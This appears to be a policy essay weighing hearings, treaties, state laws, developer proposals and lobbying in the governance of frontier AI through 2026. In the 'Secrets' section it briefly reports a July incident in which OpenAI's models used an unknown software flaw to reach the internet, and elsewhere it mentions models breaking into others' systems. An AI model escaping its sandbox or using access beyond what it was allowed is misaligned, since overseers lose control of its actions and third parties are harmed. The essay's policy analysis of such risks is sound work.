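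Trade rules gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol, because those that stayed out could no longer buy the controlled chemicals from members or sell to them. In a prisoner's dilemma, this kind of change makes joint restraint stable by removing the advantage of staying out. *An International Climate Success Story*, by the Climate Leadership Council, which campaigns on climate policy, gives trade mechanisms part of the credit for the treaty's success. Chemnick (2022), in *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate*, adds that the treaty is binding, has penalties for members who break it, and pays poorer countries to comply.

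Governments accepted the first limits in the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still debating what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. David Fahey, a co-chair of the treaty's scientific panel, recalled in Scientific American's *How the Montreal Protocol Helped Save Earth from a Climate Time Bomb* that research flights into the hole in 1987 gave the pivotal evidence that chlorine was destroying ozone. Those flights took place in August and September, and diplomats signed the treaty on 16 September, so the evidence came in time to strengthen the treaty later but not to settle the debate before the first limits were agreed.

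This weakens the argument that states must wait for proof of loss of control before they negotiate. However, the diplomats of 1987 already knew about the ozone hole, which British scientists had reported two months after the Vienna Convention. That discovery probably did more than the convention to bring about the protocol. Because of the convention, though, negotiations were already under way, with a deadline, when the hole was reported.

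Measurement helped again once the limits were in force. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell soon afterwards. Air sampling cannot detect the training of a forbidden AI model. Inspectors can count chips and estimate computing power, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount, so a fixed limit on computing power does less to limit danger each year.

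AI therefore has few producers, as in the ozone case, but it lacks substitutes, as in the climate case. A framework treaty would be a reasonable way to prepare for limits, but expecting them as quickly as for ozone is too optimistic. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention of 2003 took nine years to produce its first protocol, on smuggling, which came into force only in 2018. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* warns that negotiations for such treaties can fail or produce an unworkable text, and that they cost a great deal long before they bring any benefit.

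### What 224 studies found about treaties

Ozone and climate are only two cases, but in 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of all the quantitative studies they could find on whether treaties work. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies, Hoffman wrote in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, only 82 of those studies gave enough detail for a combined statistical analysis, which covered 53 treaties.

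Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. Environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had worse human rights practices and more child labour afterwards. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that breaking them has few consequences.

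Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. Complaint, oversight and transparency procedures made no detectable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. That would rule out most framework agreements, which rely on meetings and reports.

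The conclusion is too strong for the evidence because governments choose which treaties to join. They may join a human rights treaty because their record is bad, or a trade treaty because trade is already growing. The evidence on enforcement has the same problem. States may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intended to keep, which would make the sanctions look more effective than they are.

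The method may also favour trade. The reviewers converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). A larger sample therefore tends to produce a larger z-statistic even when the effect is the same. Suppose two treaties each improve some outcome by 2 points, and the outcome has a standard deviation of 20. A study of the first treaty with 400 observations has a standard error of 1 and a z-statistic of 2. A study of the second with 40,000 observations has a standard error of 0.1 and a z-statistic of 20. Trade studies can use large samples because economists have yearly figures for thousands of pairs of countries, while wars and naval collisions are rare.

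Individual treaties can also differ from the average. Environmental treaties as a group showed no effect, yet almost nobody doubts that the Montreal Protocol worked. Its success fits the finding on enforcement, since the treaty has penalties and trade restrictions. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the review's published protocol, set out the comparisons by policy area, enforcement and number of countries in advance, so the reviewers did not go looking for a pattern after seeing the results.

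The finding on oversight and transparency is a problem for proposals that rely on inspecting AI developers. In theory, inspection can make restraint stable, but only if the other side responds when inspectors find cheating. A treaty that only sends inspectors' reports to a committee may achieve as little as the reviewers found.

Two other results are more favourable to early steps. Studies that measured a treaty's effect from the date of signing found larger effects than those that measured it from ratification, and studies that measured it from entry into force found none. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiations may change what governments do, through public attention and contact between officials. Governments may also sign when they have already decided to change, in which case the treaty only records their decision.

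Treaties from small forums also did better than those from large ones, and Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus that fewer than about five countries seemed to work best. That favours an agreement among the main AI powers over one for the whole UN. But the review covered only treaties between three or more countries, so it excluded the Moscow-Washington hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and would also have excluded an AI channel between Washington and Beijing.

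## What the measures have cost in practice

The hearings and talks on AI have cost much less money than treaty negotiations, which can go on for years before they bring any benefit. But the hearings and talks may also have drawbacks that don't appear in budgets, such as delaying a law or letting a company gain influence over the rules it must follow.

### Money and staff

Congressional committees have yearly budgets rather than a separate budget for each hearing. Brudnick (2025) reports in *House Committee Funding* that the House authorised $393.3 million for nearly all its committees for 2025 and 2026 together. The 2026 amounts included $15.5 million for the Oversight Committee, $15.25 million for Judiciary, $14.5 million for Energy and Commerce, and $7.8 million for Science. The U.S. Senate's *Authorizing expenditures by committees of the Senate* (2025) allows its Judiciary Committee $15.5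 million for the 2026 fiscal year and its Commerce Committee $10.7 million.

A hearing uses only a small part of a committee's yearly budget. If ten staff members who each cost $200,000 a year spent three months preparing for one, that would cost $500,000, or about 3 per cent of the Senate Judiciary Committee's yearly budget. Most hearings probably cost far less.

Congressional committees are shorter of expertise than of money. The Senate let its Judiciary Committee spend at most $125,000 on outside consultants that year, which would buy little time from anyone who could earn a salary at a frontier AI developer. The House Science Committee asked for $18.6 million over two years and got $15.2 million. A serious inquiry into AI would therefore take staff away from other subjects, unless Congress created a select committee. The House's select committee on competition with China has $5.25 million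 for 2026, and a select committee on AI might need about as much.

The American government's own testing is also cheap. U.S. House members (2026) wrote that Congress had given the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) $55 million for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's budget at $11.0 million, about 0.6 per cent of NIST's $1.85 billion. The administration has asked for $28.0 million for the centre in the 2027 fiscal year, although it wants to cut NIST's overall budget.

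Summits cost more. The two-day summit at Bletchley Park cost one British department £27.7 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. At the exchange rate of the time, that would pay for the American testing centre for about three years. PublicTechnology (2023) put the British government's spending on AI over the previous decade at £2.5 billion, so the summit cost about a ninth of an average year's spending. The summit also took up officials' time. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a government witness said that the summit and the new safety institute had absorbed so much effort that ministers talked mostly about safety, and that he wished they had given innovation equal emphasis.

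United Nations work can be very cheap. A General Assembly budget committee estimated that a resolution on military AI would add $143,800 to UN costs in 2025. The UN's new scientific panel on AI presumably costs more, since it has 40 members and must publish a report every year. The panel also began without full political support, because the United States asked for a recorded vote on its members, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

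### Did the early steps delay laws?

Altman first asked the Senate for licensing in May 2023, and by December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI. President Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 that told federal agencies to start writing rules, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. GZERO Media (2024) wrote that the Biden administration's biggest win was probably the voluntary agreements of August 2024, in which OpenAI and Anthropic let the government test new models before release.

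Three states have passed binding laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties these laws impose.

| State law | Takes effect | What large frontier developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
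| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, pay for a yearly independent audit |

These laws provide some of the mandatory warnings that Congress lacks, but they are weaker than Altman's 2023 proposal because none of them requires a company to get a licence before releasing a model.

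The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul probably made these laws easier to write. The laws are much harder to connect to the hearings in Congress. State legislators may have acted because Congress held hearings and then did nothing, but they could have seen that Congress was not acting even if it had held no hearings.

If these measures have delayed legislation anywhere, Britain is the best candidate. Soon after the Bletchley summit, a committee asked Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, whether to expect an AI bill in that session of Parliament. She said no, and that Britain was "investing more than any other nation in AI safety" (UK Parliament). In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked what the government was doing to make companies keep the promises they made in Seoul. The minister, Clark, answered that she expected them to stand by their agreements and that the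 AI Security Institute was in discussions with the major developers (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

In both answers, a minister offered a voluntary measure when a member asked about a firmer one. However, the British government had said in March 2023, before announcing the summit, that it did not want to legislate at first. The summit may have made that position easier to defend without causing it.

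The hearings probably did little to help or hinder legislation in Congress. Bills stalled because the parties did not agree, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described warnings from the industry as running into "political intransigence". ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. A strict bill would have had to get past him with or without hearings.

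His administration did restrict particular models in 2026, without a new law. Nolan reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6. She noted that officials had acted with few rules and little transparency. Hearings did not prevent this stronger action, and lawmakers could now use one to ask officials how they chose which models to hold back.

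### The fight over state laws

A weak federal measure would do more harm if it replaced state laws that already work. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote came less than two months after Ted Cruz's hearing on removing barriers to AI, so if the hearing was meant to build support for overriding the states, it failed.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the main elements of the three state laws into a federal law that would override them. Khan (2026) analysed the proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. Congress could override the state laws in a single sentence, but the federal system would depend on tests for loss of control that nobody has yet developed. Khan warned that if Congress overrode the state laws first, companies would face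 neither those laws nor a working federal one for some years.

Khan's warning is persuasive because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement is ready. OpenAI has since said that states should continue to act until Congress does. In September it endorsed four more California bills, some of which it had not supported before, and said the recent jump in AI capabilities had led it to reconsider.

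This evidence is too imprecise to show whether a hearing's chance of displacing a law exceeds about 7 per cent, the level above which a hearing does net harm in the theory section's calculation. The British answers suggest that displacement happens. The state laws suggest that an early step can also help a stronger one, at least when a different legislature is willing to take the stronger step.

### What developers propose

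A company that testifies or meets officials can influence the rules it will have to follow. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared the plans for regulation that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published in 2026. All three wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before release, and none wanted a broad crackdown on AI.

| Author | Existing body he would imitate | Who would be in charge | Power over a new model |
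|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency | It could block a release from the start |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers | A body that the industry funds and the government oversees | Its reviews would start as voluntary and could become compulsory |
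| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The International Atomic Energy Agency | An international forum led by the United States | It could limit access to advanced models and markets |

Amodei's plan would restrict his own company most directly, because officials could stop it from selling a finished model. OpenAI's June plan is more detailed than Altman's international one and less restrictive for developers than Amodei's. It would require a federal test before release, but Khan points out that the testers could not block the model, and that the company could release it if the testers missed a deadline. The testing centre has a budget of $11 million, so it might miss many deadlines.

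On 28 July more than 1,200 staff at the companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their successors faster than people can understand or control. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among those who signed, and Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped shape the text, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

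The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet, so signing it required little, and a company that never intended to slow down could have let its staff sign. The statement's request is still useful to governments because verification takes longer to prepare than any other part of an agreement. Anthropic had argued in June that, without co-ordination, a slowdown would help the "least cautious" developers catch up. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company wanted a way to check that rivals had really stopped.

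OpenAI asked for more in September, when its head of global affairs called for compulsory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Lehane admitted that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" for the worst risks, and wanted companies to promptly notify any organisation whose systems their models had broken into. He wrote that industry standards should complement binding rules, not replace them. Twenty days later, when there were still no binding rules, Trump and the heads of several companies signed their voluntary accord.

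### Lobbying and the charge of self-interest

Companies can make their case to Congress through lobbyists, without a hearing. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The six House and Senate committees whose budgets are given above together have about $79 million for 2026, for all the subjects they cover. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

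The two best-known specialist AI developers spend less on lobbying than the older technology companies, but their spending is growing fast. From April to June 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, both records, according to Quartz (2026). Together they spent about $5.7 million in the first half of the year, more than half the annual budget of the government centre that tests their models. Companies do not always lobby for weaker rules. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbying covered subjects including export controls and AI safety standards.

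Critics think the companies are setting their own terms. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, said the leading companies were building "a wall or a moat" around their sector and using safety to justify it (Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026)). Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution might attract investors.

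Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried, that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, thought safety rules for models that anyone can download could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

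The companies dispute this. An Anthropic spokesperson said it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Amodei argues that downloadable models are harder to keep safe because a developer cannot withdraw them or update their safeguards once people have copies. Lehane wrote that strict rules should apply only to the few companies with the most capable systems, so that start-ups would be exempt.

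Both sides could be right, because a rule can reduce a real danger and also protect the companies that can afford to comply with it. Khan suggests judging how much protection a rule gives by what happens when a start-up becomes a serious competitor. An exemption for small companies does not help the start-up then, since it must pay for the same audits as OpenAI. The effect on competition depends on where legislators set the threshold and who pays for the tests, and OpenAI's June plan left both open.

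Committees have reason to question the companies in public, provided that other witnesses can answer them, because critics cannot correct claims made in private meetings. Altman met congressional leaders in the same week that OpenAI published its June plan. If committees stopped inviting chief executives, the companies would still have lobbyists, but the public would no longer have a transcript of what the executives told Congress.

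### Secrets

Questioning a developer in public could expose information that helps attackers. In the July incident, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. If a senator had made an executive describe the flaw on television before anyone fixed it, the description could have helped criminals use it. The AI hearings of 2023 to 2025 carried little of this risk because members had no internal documents to ask about, but better-prepared hearings would carry more.

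Trade secrets are a weaker reason for refusing to answer. Under OpenAI's June plan, companies would publish safety reports but could leave out anything that might harm security or reveal proprietary information. Khan thought these categories were "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She proposed that companies also give a regulator the full reports in confidence, and that someone independent settle disputes over what they leave out.

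A committee could do much the same by taking the sensitive evidence in a closed session and then asking about the decisions in public. It would not need new powers, because the Senate has authorised its Judiciary Committee to subpoena witnesses to depositions conducted by staff. Members would have to keep the evidence secret, and the public would have to trust their summary of it. A committee should therefore close only the parts of a session that deal with unrepaired flaws or technical methods. The public can safely hear when a company learned of an incident and who decided to continue testing.

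### Concessions to China

Talks with a rival government could have a different hidden drawback if one side demands something in return for attending. The obvious concession for the United States would be to loosen its export controls on advanced chips, as Xi wanted. Trump does not seem to have made that concession in the autumn of 2026, since his administration tightened the controls just before the Shenzhen meeting.

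Smaller concessions would be much harder to see. Officials could approve a particular export licence, or leave a Chinese company off a sanctions list, without ever mentioning AI safety. The risk of such hidden concessions is greater because the same officials negotiate on AI and trade. Congress could limit that risk by asking the Commerce Department to report licence decisions made shortly before and after each round of talks. Members would then know which decisions to ask about, although the reports would not prove a bargain.

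### The cost of waiting

Supporters of early action weigh these costs against the possible harm from doing nothing. Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands how serious the stakes are (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). People who share Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk believe those stakes include everyone's life.

A rough calculation shows why supporters care so little about the price of a hearing. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million each, and counting only the 340 million people in the United States, a $500,000 hearing would justify its cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in seven billion. The direct cost is therefore a poor reason to refuse a hearing. However, nobody could measure an effect that small, and the calculation does not show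 whether a hearing lowers the risk or raises it by delaying a law.

Their argument about time has better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed development over safety concerns and then resumed after adding safeguards, according to Axios, so without government involvement the companies decide how long a pause lasts. Preparing governments to take on that role is slow. Congress passed a law in 2022 that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of an incident they must report. The United States and China agreed on an AI incident channel in September 2026 without defining an incident, and if they take as long, they will still have no settled definition in the autumn of 2030.
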